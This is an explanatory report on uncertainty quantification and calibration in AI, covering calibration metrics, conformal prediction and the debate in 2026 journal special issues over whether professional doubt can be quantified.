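# Uncertainty Quantification and Reliability of AI Systems as a Theme of Journal Special Issues in 2026

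## Uncertainty, calibration and reliability explained

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely an AI system's output is to be wrong, or by how much, and checking that the estimate is reliable. Weather forecasters and statisticians worked on the problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 2026 several journals devoted special issues to it, including *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* and *RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) lists inconsistent terminology across disciplines among the field's basic difficulties, so this section defines the main terms using a single example.

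*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a medical classifier that takes a scan of a patient's eye and outputs the probability of retinal disease. Suppose it outputs 80%. Whether or not the patient has the disease, that single result cannot show that 80% was the right number and 70% the wrong one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) raises the same puzzle about predictions of 0.6 and 0.9, and resolves it by looking at many predictions together. Of 100 scans that get 80%, about 80 should come from patients who have the disease.

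Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gopalan and Hu (2025) define it formally in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. In their definition, x is a case, p(x) is the probability the model gives it, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The model is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs. This means that the event occurs in a share v of the cases given probability v. A clinic with a calibrated classifier can therefore work out how many of its 100 patients are ill, but not which ones, a limit that Höltgen stresses.

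### What a classifier outputs

A classifier outputs a probability distribution, which gives each possible answer a number, with all the numbers adding up to one. A program that reads handwritten zip codes, for example, scores each of the ten digits and returns the one with the highest score. People usually treat that top score as the model's confidence, the probability that its answer is correct. In the retinal case, which has only two possible answers, a 10% probability of disease means the model answers "healthy" with 90% confidence.

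The score is not necessarily a reliable probability. Training mainly rewards correct answers and discourages confident errors only to some extent, so Rudner and Toner see no reason to think that a score of 99.9% marks a safer answer than a score of 95%. The scores also have to sum to one whatever the input. If a bug has been squashed across the page, the zip-code reader still spreads 100% over ten digits, because it has no "none of the above" option. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that wrongly labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and another "stone wall" at 88%. A model is overconfident if its answers are right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

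### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well a score separates two kinds of case, whatever the score's numerical level. The usual measure is AUROC. In medicine, this is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. When the score is a system's confidence in its own answers, AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones in the same way. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

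A classifier can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, suppose four classifiers are each given the same 100 scans, 20 of which show disease, and each labels a scan diseased if it assigns a probability of disease above 50%.

| Classifier | Probabilities given | Accuracy | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% for every scan | 80% | Yes | 0.50 |
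| Coarse | 36% for 50 scans (18 diseased), 4% for 50 scans (2 diseased) | 80% | Yes | 0.75 |
| Sharp | 80% for 20 scans (16 diseased), 5% for 80 scans (4 diseased) | 92% | Yes | 0.88 |
| Inflated | 99% and 40% for the same two groups as Sharp | 92% | No | 0.88 |

Constant gives every scan the base rate, the overall frequency of the disease, so its output doesn't distinguish between patients. It is perfectly calibrated because it gives all 100 scans 20% and 20 of them are diseased. Its accuracy is 80% because it classifies every scan as healthy. Coarse has the same accuracy, but a doctor would much prefer it because, as Rudner and Toner point out, a patient at 30% and a patient at 0.1% call for different follow-up, even though neither scan would count as "likely diseased". Inflated sorts the scans just as Sharp does, so the two have the same accuracy and AUROC, but only 5% of the scans that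 Inflated puts at 40% are diseased.

*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid with arguing around 1980 that a calibrated forecaster need not be informative. It gives the example of two weathermen who can both be calibrated, one who always announces a 50% chance of rain and another who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now the best-known overall score for such forecasts, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

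*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian football matches with the betting market. The model's probabilities were well calibrated and the market's were mildly underconfident, but the market still forecast better because its probabilities were sharper, meaning further from the base rate where the evidence allowed. The paper concludes that the model's probabilities were still trustworthy despite this, and could be used for any decision that depends on the probability itself.

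The opposite failure, good discrimination with bad calibration, does more damage in medicine. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing on AUROC alone would therefore favour the model that selects nearly twice as many men for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues noted that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a more recent review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports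 that studies of machine learning models still omit calibration more often than any other measure.

### What a calibrated number leaves open

In the table, a single diseased scan might get 20% from Constant, 36% from Coarse and 80% from Sharp, although all three models are calibrated. These numbers don't contradict each other because each model averages over a different group of cases, as Gopalan and Hu explain for rain forecasts. The probability that this patient is ill therefore depends on which features the model uses to group patients. Höltgen discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie. That figure presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her another.

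The guarantee also holds only on average. A model can be calibrated over a whole population but miscalibrated for patients with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect the overall measure. Gopalan and Hu would not trust such a model with decisions about those patients. One remedy, multicalibration, also requires calibration within each of many subgroups, though someone still has to choose the subgroups.

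### Reliability, and when to rely on a model

Reliability is a property of a system in use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, uses an engineering definition in which a reliable system does what its users require, without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means little until those making it specify what counts as a failure, the conditions of use, and the evidence. Reporting average accuracy on a benchmark does not specify any of these.

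In the forecasting literature, "reliability" often means calibration error. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the term this way, so a reliability of 0 is the best possible result. In this report, the word always has its engineering meaning.

Uncertainty estimates contribute to reliability by making failures easier to anticipate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. They divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm failures cause. They observe that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish an agent that fails on recognisable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Their measure of predictability includes both calibration and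 discrimination.

A good uncertainty estimate does not by itself make a model right more often. Coarse, in the table, is wrong on 20% of scans. If a clinic accepts its verdict on the 50 scans that got 4% and sends the other 50 to a doctor, the error rate among the accepted scans is only 4%. Constant is just as accurate and just as perfectly calibrated, but the clinic can't divide its scans this way because they all get the same estimate. Discrimination makes the division possible, and calibration lets the clinic predict the error rate in each group.

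Deferral means passing a case to a person or another system, and abstention means declining to answer. Pan and colleagues would count abstaining or escalating as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. That seems right only up to a point, because a system that always abstained would never give a wrong answer but would be useless. In the clinic's case, a doctor has to spend time on half the scans, and whether such trade-offs make high-stakes use safer depends on much besides the numbers.

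### Sources of uncertainty, and changes in the data

Two equally uncertain predictions can call for different responses, depending on where the uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might assign 50% to each answer in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness, and further tosses would not remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and looking the word up in a dictionary would remove it.

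A single probability does not reveal which kind is present. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from thin data. If a decision has to be made at once, the source of the uncertainty may not matter. It matters when someone can wait, refuse or collect more information. The boundary also moves with the setting. Two classes of object that overlap on a single measurement may separate cleanly once a second measurement is available, and uncertainty that looked irreducible then disappears. (A standard formula splits a model's total uncertainty into the two parts, and researchers dispute whether it does so properly.)

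Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. A self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads will have almost no training data on snow, which is common in a Boston winter. A scan classifier may fail at a second hospital because the equipment is different. Shift can make the uncertainty estimate wrong as well as the answer, since developers can check calibration only on cases whose outcomes are already known. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model of coronary artery disease that researchers built from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. Engineers can prepare for shifts they foresee, such as a planned move to Boston, but Rudner and Toner warn against taking high confidence as proof of safety because other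 shifts are unforeseen.

### The forms an uncertainty estimate takes

So far the estimate has been a probability. This is the strongest kind of claim, because anyone with enough recorded outcomes can check whether events occur as often as the probabilities imply and whether events given higher probabilities occur more often.

An interval is more natural for a quantity such as tomorrow's maximum temperature. If two forecasts are each meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value, one of 82 to 88°F expresses more uncertainty than one of 83 to 85°F. The equivalent for a classifier is a prediction set, such as "this digit is a 1 or a 7". Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true answer. The width or size also matters, because a set of all ten digits always contains the right one but doesn't help identify it.

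Some methods produce only a score for ranking cases by uncertainty. For example, developers may train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree, because disagreement tends to mark unfamiliar inputs. A disagreement of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of error, but developers can still use the score to list the most doubtful cases first or set a threshold above which the system abstains. To turn the score into a probability, they have to compare it with outcomes on known cases.

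Chatbots often express doubt with phrases such as "probably" or "I am not certain". Users can understand these phrases without training, but the phrases have no agreed numerical value. A researcher can count how often statements marked "probably" are true, but must then decide what frequency the word should correspond to.

### Why generated text is harder

A language model has a probability distribution too, over an unlimited number of possible strings of text. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes generative models in general as learned distributions from which a program draws samples, with classification as a special case. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), the program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.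 A 20-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.12, which does not mean it has a 12% chance of being true.

One meaning can also have many wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small open model. On an opinion question, the model's token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the sampled answers all took the same position, so a measure of uncertainty over wordings would wrongly indicate that the model was unsure of its position. Grouping answers by meaning can also mislead, since the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed with each other but were wrong.

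Many requests have several right answers. If a user asks how to fix a broken lamp, a model could give half a dozen different sound replies, and the variety among them would reflect the question more than any gap in the model's knowledge. Measured calibration also depends on how "right" is defined. Testing whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time requires marking each answer right or wrong, and Liang and colleagues find that researchers often don't state their criterion for doing so. Some require an exact match with a reference answer, while others accept the same meaning in different words. A model's answers and confidence levels can therefore appear calibrated under the lenient rule but overconfident under the strict one.

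## The journal special issues of 2026

Testing calibration assumes that every question has a right answer. In 2026, the Royal Society journal *Philosophical Transactions A* published ten articles about a method that relies on this assumption. Meanwhile, the editors of *RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, a new Royal Statistical Society journal, asked for papers on professional questions where they think the assumption fails.

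### Ten articles on conformal prediction

On 28 August, Davie (2026), of Royal Society Publishing, announced that the theme issue "Advancing uncertainty quantification in AI systems" had recently been published and was free to read. Three of its six guest editors, Khuong An Nguyen, Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk, work at Royal Holloway, University of London. The others are Rina Foygel Barber of the University of Chicago, Vicky Copley of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Johanna Ziegel of ETH Zurich.

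*Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, by Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, describes the spread of AI into medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and financial risk assessment, where users want predictions they can trust. As models grow larger and more complex, it gets harder to explain a prediction or say how much confidence it deserves. The editors chose conformal prediction as the framework for the whole issue. It uses a model's errors on known cases to turn each new output into a prediction set that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses.

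The method is attractive partly because it works on top of almost any model, including one that gives no uncertainty estimate of its own, and doesn't require strong assumptions about how the data arise. The editors note that AstraZeneca has used conformal methods to reduce the number of compounds it has to test in the laboratory, and that the *Washington Post* has used them to forecast ranges of likely election results. They also acknowledge in the preface that the basic guarantee needs exchangeability and holds on average over cases, and they cite proofs that limit what any method with such guarantees can establish about a particular case.

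Three of the articles are surveys. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers that apply conformal prediction to language models and sorted the methods into six groups, one of which covers abstention. Löfström and colleagues surveyed how researchers build uncertainty into explainable AI methods, which give people reasons for a model's output. Papadopoulos reviewed multi-label prediction, in which one case can have several correct labels, such as a photograph of a dog and a car.

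Four articles extend the theory:

- Allen and colleagues developed a way to predict a whole probability distribution, with a guarantee of calibration on new data.
- Deliu and Liseo asked how conformal calibration and Bayesian inference, which updates prior beliefs in the light of data, can complement each other.
- Angelopoulos worked on conformal risk control, which limits errors other than leaving out the true answer (the share of a tumour that an image model misses, for example). He extended it to losses that do not steadily rise or fall as the user adjusts a setting.
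- Cabezas and colleagues applied conformal calibration to simulation-based inference, in which scientists use a simulator to work out which hidden parameters could have produced their data.

The last three articles are applications. Copley and Hiett checked whether synthetic images are faithful and varied enough, Luo and colleagues forecast train delays, and Mabtoul and colleagues built prediction sets for neural networks that stand in for fluid-dynamics simulations. None of these concerns medicine, driving or finance, the uses the editors open their preface with. Going by the editors' descriptions, none of the ten articles is mainly about how people use the estimates to make decisions. The issue therefore provides good evidence that the mathematics is advancing, but much weaker evidence that high-stakes decisions have improved.

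### The call for papers on uncertainty in the era of AI

On 31 March, *Call for Papers* (Chiappa, 2026) invited submissions to "Uncertainty in the Era of AI", a special issue of *RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*. Silvia Chiappa edits the journal with Neil Lawrence and Sach Mukherjee. Some of their reasons for the issue are statistical. Developers train models on huge datasets that are not independent draws from a single source, which makes classical techniques harder to apply. Generative training prioritizes plausibility over correctness, and uncertainty accumulates over a long dialogue or when several agents work together.

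The editors' other reason is that professionals in healthcare, law and education face doubts that do not reduce to percentages. They therefore want progress on two tracks, better theory for measuring uncertainty and a say for professional communities in how AI systems communicate it. The call has five themes:

- new taxonomies of uncertainty, with room for ethical, cultural and contextual kinds
- the difference between what people don't know and what is open to interpretation, and how a system could signal the latter without putting a false number on it
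- new methods for generative models, including measures of uncertainty over meanings and ways to track reliability across several agents
- visualisation and communication, including displays that link uncertainty to the decision that follows
- professional practice, including empirical studies of how communicating uncertainty affects experts' judgement, accuracy and agency

The original submission deadline was 31 May, but the Royal Statistical Society's *Welcome to the RSS Publications* page later gave 31 August. Reviewers still had to read the submissions after that, so the issue was probably not yet out in early October 2026. Until it appears, the call for papers and the position paper behind it are the best guide to its contents.

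### Issues in other journals

Nguyen also co-edited a smaller collection of six papers on conformal prediction in *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Carlsson, Cherubin and Nguyen (2026), writing as insiders, describe the method in *Preface* as "emerging as the de facto standard tool" for quantifying uncertainty and reliability in high-stakes uses. Gammerman and Vovk, who helped edit the *Philosophical Transactions* issue, are insiders too, having written the first book on conformal prediction with Shafer in 2005, and Barber is a co-author of a forthcoming textbook.

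Cuzzolin's call for a special issue of *Entropy*, *Uncertainty Quantification and Robustness in Modern Artificial Intelligence*, has a deadline of 31 July 2026. It lists ensembles, Bayesian deep learning, evidential neural networks, interval methods and credal sets (sets of probability distributions, for cases where the evidence doesn't single one out), but not conformal prediction. Cuzzolin also considers some basic questions open, such as how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and how to evaluate a model that reports its uncertainty, so the field doesn't yet have a standard tool for everything.

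A separate *Philosophical Transactions A* issue, "Safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems", approaches reliability by looking at how systems fail. Its guest editors, Desmond Higham and Ajitha Rajan, define safety as fulfilling functional requirements, security as withstanding malicious or accidental disturbance, and robustness as adapting to changes in a system's surroundings and training data. Higham gives an example of a security attack in which the editors altered the pixels in a scan of a handwritten sentence, "A robot may not injure a human being". An AI system read "not" as "now", although people could see no difference between the original and altered scans. Such an attack is also difficult for conformal prediction, because the attacker deliberately chooses a new case that behaves differently from the calibration cases.

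The issue covers autonomous driving, weather forecasting, chest X-rays and age verification. It includes an opinion piece by Tamara Kolda on whether AI is safe for safety-critical systems, and an article in which technologists at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, argue for making users' safety central to design.

Uncertainty is a smaller theme in two American collections. According to Amstat News' *‘JASA’ Special Issue Explores the Role of Statistical Science in AI Revolution* (2026), the editors of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* special issue "Statistical Science in AI" focused on core AI problems where statistics can help, what statistical theory can contribute, and new models and methods of analysis. Xihong Lin, who guest-edited the issue with Susan Murphy, names rigorous uncertainty quantification as one of its aims. The *Journal of Data Science* published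 "Statistical Aspects of Trustworthy Machine Learning" in January 2026, after a 2024 workshop in Banff. Yan (2026), in *Journal of Data Science, 26(1)*, lists uncertainty among its subjects, along with interpretability, fairness, robustness, privacy and transparency, but none of the 13 main articles has "uncertainty" in its title.

### The argument that some uncertainty is interpretation

The Royal Statistical Society call takes much of its language from a position paper that the same journal published in November 2025. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that a probability cannot express many of the doubts that matter most in professional work. Lawrence, an editor of the journal, is one of the paper's 15 authors. In an interview with Flynn (2026), in *Inside ‘RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence’*, he presented the paper as an invitation to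 discussion rather than a definitive answer.

The authors are happy for a system to tell a doctor that an infection is 70% likely to be bacterial, given the symptoms and test results, or to estimate a pupil's command of grammar from past marks. They object to using numbers for what they call hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. For example, two good teachers could read the same essay, know the same facts about the pupil and still disagree about whether the pupil's reading of a novel shows cultural bias or just weak analysis.

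Uncertainty about a contested interpretation differs from the two usual kinds, which come from missing knowledge and from chance. A dictionary can resolve doubt about what a Swahili word means, and a tossed coin eventually lands, but a disagreement over interpretation may never be resolved. When people disagree about what the outcome was, nobody can check a stated probability against it, and a figure of 70% would suggest that there is a fact to be discovered.

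Delacroix and colleagues' main example is a physician whose patient comes in often with vague, changing complaints, a pattern that might indicate domestic abuse. A diagnostic system could give confident scores for one medical condition after another and still leave the physician with the harder questions of how to read the symptoms if psychological trauma is affecting how they present, what to record when the patient's safety is at stake as well as her health, and when to ask directly, given that disclosure carries its own risks.

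Instead of a score, they would have the system suggest that the pattern calls for attention to the patient's family life, and that giving the patient more time to talk might bring out something relevant. They think numbers narrow attention to particular variables, while open prompts like this widen it. They also fear that physicians who work only with what a system can quantify will lose the ability to notice the rest. The paper supports this claim about how skills change over time with examples and philosophical argument, but no experiment.

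Delacroix and colleagues want the profession to decide when such a prompt appears and what it says, through a process they call participatory refinement. In the abuse case, a group of physicians, ethicists and patient advocates would draw up a protocol covering the prompt's triggers and wording, and revise it with experience. Software would collect the group's changes and help it compare alternatives. This differs from letting each doctor adjust the settings, because the aim is for the profession to agree on which kinds of doubt matter. Delacroix and colleagues accept that the process would take time, although buyers usually want an AI system to save time.

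Delacroix gave a smaller example in an interview with Flynn (2026), in *Beyond Quantification*. A GP notices that an AI answer left out key diagnostic tools and that relying on it could have been very dangerous. The GP flags it, and other GPs discuss how the system should express incompleteness in future. The procedure is sensible, but it deals with an omission, which doctors could measure by listing the tools that belong in the answer and counting how often the system leaves them out. The example therefore supports participation better than it supports the idea that the uncertainty can't be measured.

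### The reply that someone still has to decide

Whether the physician writes something in the record or leaves it blank, she is making a decision. Whether someone is abusing this patient is a question of fact, even if it is hard to establish. It makes sense to assign a probability to that, and to whether the abuser will see the record. How to weigh the patient's safety against her privacy is a question of values. Delacroix and colleagues treat all three as parts of a single interpretive problem, which makes more of the case look unquantifiable than really is.

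Simple arithmetic shows how the factual and ethical parts of the decision fit together. Suppose one doctor thinks that failing to record real abuse is four times as bad as recording a mistaken suspicion. She does less expected harm by recording whenever the probability of abuse is above 20%. A colleague who thinks it is nine times as bad should record above 10%. If both put the probability at 15% for the same patient, only the colleague will record the suspicion. If anything, agreeing on the probability makes their ethical disagreement easier to see, since they can't attribute it to different readings of the symptoms.

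The paper has a point here, because the arithmetic leaves out the harm that recording even a correct suspicion can do, for example if the abuser reads the notes. The amount of harm depends on this patient's home and on what she wants, which the doctor is likely to learn by talking to her. The calculation could include more probabilities, but a doctor who looks only at the score might never have the conversation needed to estimate them.

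Vague expressions of doubt are also hard to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls Philip Tetlock's finding that experts who make vague forecasts rarely have to answer for them. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Harford is writing about predictions of AI catastrophe, but the point also applies to a message that a consultation "warrants attention to family dynamics", which can hardly be wrong about any one patient. A system could print that message at every appointment, much like a forecaster who always announces the base rate, and doctors would soon stop reading it. Lawrence himself worries that AI systems produce overconfident answers without accountability, and unquantified doubt doesn't obviously make them more accountable.

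This objection is weaker against the system as a whole than against a single message. Researchers could compare clinics with and without the prompt, and count how many patients disclose abuse and how many come to harm. Delacroix and colleagues call for systematic evaluation of how different expressions of uncertainty affect the quality of professional judgement, but they don't say how to measure that quality. Their proposal would be much easier to defend if it specified the measure.

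They also complain that AI systems offer statistics about groups when a physician needs to know about the individual patient. *Personalised Uncertainty Quantification in Artificial Intelligence* raises nearly the same concern and recommends a rigorous uncertainty estimate for each person, which decision-makers would weigh against other considerations. It describes conformal prediction as one promising way to produce such estimates. Because the basic conformal guarantee is itself an average, more quantification can narrow the gap between group statistics and knowledge about a particular patient, but under present theory it won't eliminate that gap.

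### What the two programmes share

The two issues overlap more than the title *Beyond Quantification* suggests. Both sets of editors are concerned with high-stakes use and want better ways to measure the uncertainty of generative models. Ashby and colleagues' survey would fit the Royal Statistical Society's theme on methods with little change, and Löfström and colleagues' review of explanations touches its theme on communication. Delacroix and colleagues argue only that calibration, prediction sets and the other methods in the *Philosophical Transactions* issue do not extend to the interpretive questions. Their argument does not count against using these methods for questions that have a right answer, such as whether an infection is bacterial.

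The Royal Statistical Society call adds the study of professionals at work and the idea that they should help design what they see. The conformal articles have no counterpart to hermeneutic uncertainty. A prediction set shows a doctor several possible answers, but the method assumes that one of them is true. Even multi-label prediction, which allows several correct labels, requires people to agree on what those labels are.

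The programmes depend on each other most when a system has to decide whether to raise a concern. A panel of physicians and patient advocates can choose the wording of a prompt about possible abuse, but a computer still needs a rule for when to show it, and the rule will miss some patients and wrongly flag others. Statisticians can estimate both error rates from past cases where the facts later came out, but they can't say how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one patient. Conformal prediction also leaves the user to choose the error rate.

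## Measuring and correcting calibration

To check calibration, an evaluator needs a record of the system's past answers, its confidence in each, and whether each was right. Judging whether a free-text answer is right can be difficult, as a later section explains. Suppose a system has answered 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It gave 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 were right. It gave the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 were right. Its accuracy was therefore 75% in the high-confidence group, 60% in the low-confidence group and 69% overall.

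### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. "Reliability" here means calibration, as it does in forecasting. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. In the example, the low-confidence group's point is on the diagonal, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.6. The high-confidence group has a confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of only 0.75, so its point is 0.15 below the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

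Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers lie behind each point. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by weighting each group's gap by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

Real systems output many confidence levels, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. When a classifier chooses among many classes, they usually check only the probability of its top answer. Full calibration is a stricter standard that covers the probabilities of all the classes.

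The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this is 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09, and the positive sign indicates overconfidence. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

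The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. Suppose 33 of the 40 low-confidence answers had been right instead of 24. That group would be underconfident by 0.225, and the ECE with separate bins would be 0.18. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so the ECE would be zero.

Researchers have not settled on one way of binning. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%, so that claims of certainty would stand out. Because of these differences, readers can't safely compare ECEs across these papers.

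Smoothed versions of the ECE avoid hard boundaries by estimating accuracy at each confidence level from all the nearby answers, giving more weight to the closest. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) include smoothed diagrams in *Confidence Bench* because a tiny change in confidence can otherwise move an answer from one bin to the next and make the measured error jump. Smoothing still requires choosing which answers count as nearby. It also takes more computing, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) add in *CalArena* that such measures are often hard to extend to problems with more than two classes.

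### How much 100 answers can establish

Accuracy in each group is only an estimate. For 45 right answers out of 60, the standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 60, which is about 0.056. The usual approximate 95% interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.64 to 0.86. The stated confidence of 0.9 is outside that interval, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence about the low-confidence group is weaker. The interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.45 to 0.75, so the match between 60% confidence and 60% accuracy could easily be luck. An evaluator would need about 800 answers in the high-confidence group alone to measure that group's accuracy to within three percentage points.

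*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes the same problem in reliability diagrams, where accuracy varies widely in bins with few samples. Chance also pushes the measured ECE upwards, because gaps between confidence and accuracy count as positive in either direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gave 60 answers at 75% confidence and 40 at 60%. Over many such tests, its measured ECE would average about 0.05, even though its true calibration error is zero. Using more bins makes this worse because each contains fewer answers, while using fewer bins allows opposite errors to cancel out. A reported ECE of 0.05 on a small test set is therefore not good evidence of miscalibration.

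### Why an uninformative forecast can have a perfect ECE

Now suppose the system gave all 100 answers at 69% confidence. Since 69 of them were right, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding the doubtful answers, like that of the classifier that gave every scan 20%. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared 21 classifiers on tabular data. One that always predicted the overall class frequencies came first on a calibration measure related to the ECE, ahead of every model that had learned something about individual cases.

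The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), takes more into account. In the original example, a right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, while at 0.6 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the 100 answers is 0.222, which splits into three parts:

- The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy: 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135.
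- Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy: 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.69)² = 0.0054.
- Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139.

The Brier score is the calibration term minus resolution plus base-rate uncertainty, or 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.2220. Resolution lowers the score because it is useful to separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

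The constant forecast has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2139. That is better than the original system's score, because the original system loses more through overconfidence than it gains by separating the groups. People who trusted its 90% would be badly misled. But developers can repair the original system by relabeling the 90% answers as 75%, which removes the calibration term and lowers the Brier score to 0.2085. They can't repair the constant forecast this way, because it doesn't distinguish between the groups.

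The Brier score is also an imperfect measure of calibration because it depends partly on accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time has a base-rate uncertainty of only 0.0475, so it can get a better score than a less accurate system even if its confidence levels are less well calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, which is safe only between systems of similar accuracy and resolution.

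### Proper scores and the incentive to misreport

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 75% but reports 90% raises the expected score from 0.1875 to 0.21.

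The log score, which machine learning researchers also call negative log-likelihood, is proper too. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is again better. Confident errors raise it much more than they raise the Brier score. A wrong answer at 90% scores 2.3 and one at 99% scores 4.6, while the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the log score infinite, and Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for that reason. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If a medical system sometimes declares an illness impossible in patients who have it, an evaluator may well want such a severe penalty.

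The ECE is not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes score better by not reporting the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who always says 50% gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, while one who reports the true probabilities gets at least one third. To see how this can happen without binning, suppose ten events have true probabilities of 50%, 51% and so on up to 59%. Each honest forecast is then in a group of its own, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1, so the gap between forecast and frequency is always at least 0.41. A forecaster who said 54.5% for all ten would usually get a much lower ECE.

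Sensible bins would remove that problem, but forecasters who make a series of predictions can also misreport deliberately. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes how a forecaster can use later, predictable events to cancel earlier bad luck. Suppose someone honestly forecasts 50% for each of 100 coin tosses, and only 45 come up heads. If the forecaster then says 50% for ten events that are certain to happen, 55 of the 110 events given 50% will have happened, and the ECE will be zero, although the ten false forecasts would make the Brier score worse.

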